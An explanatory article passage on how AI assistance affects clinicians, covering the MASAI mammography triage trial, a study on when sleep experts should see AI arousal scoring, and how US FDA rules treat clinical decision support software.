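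The MASAI trial in Sweden used AI mainly to decide how many radiologists should read each scan. Two radiologists normally read every scan there. In the trial's AI group, one radiologist read the scans that the software rated as low-risk and two read those it rated as high-risk, so a scan wrongly rated as low-risk still had one reader. Radiologists in the AI group found more cancers with far less reading. The final results, published in 2026, showed that cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common in that group, within the margin the trial had set in advance. Radiologists in the AI group also saw the software's risk scores and marks, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from sorting the scans and how much came from seeing the scores and marks.

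Experts in sleep clinics search overnight recordings for arousals, brief disturbances of sleep that help to diagnose conditions such as sleep apnoea. Two experts often disagree about the same recording. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) tested when to show experts an AI's output. Eight professionals each scored about 12 hours of recordings. They worked alone, with AI help from the start, or by scoring first and then using the AI to check their work. The AI's answers sometimes came with explanations of what it had reacted to.

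With AI, the experts matched the clinic's standard more closely and agreed with one another more. They counted arousals more accurately when they used the AI as a later check. Used this way, an AI that explained its answers improved the marking of individual arousals by about 30% at the median, compared with one that gave only answers. This fits Kunar's results. Most of the experts still preferred to have help from the start because it was faster.

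The gains may be smaller than they look, because Kraft and colleagues trained the AI on the same clinical standard they used to judge the experts. An expert who copied the AI would therefore have moved closer to the standard. Copying would also have raised agreement among the experts, whether or not the AI was right. The study had only eight participants, so it is better evidence that timing matters than of the size of its effect.

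### How US rules treat the two designs

Since 2016, US law has exempted some clinical software from regulation as a medical device. Software that analyses medical images or signals, such as breast scans and sleep recordings, does not qualify. Software that makes recommendations qualifies only if, among other conditions, a clinician can independently review the reasons for them. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, excludes alarms for time-critical decisions because the clinician has no time for such a review. An urgent alert can therefore face stricter rules than a recommendation, although it does less of the clinician's work. The exemption depends on whether a clinician could check the reasons, but people often skip such checks, as they did in the space-capsule experiments.
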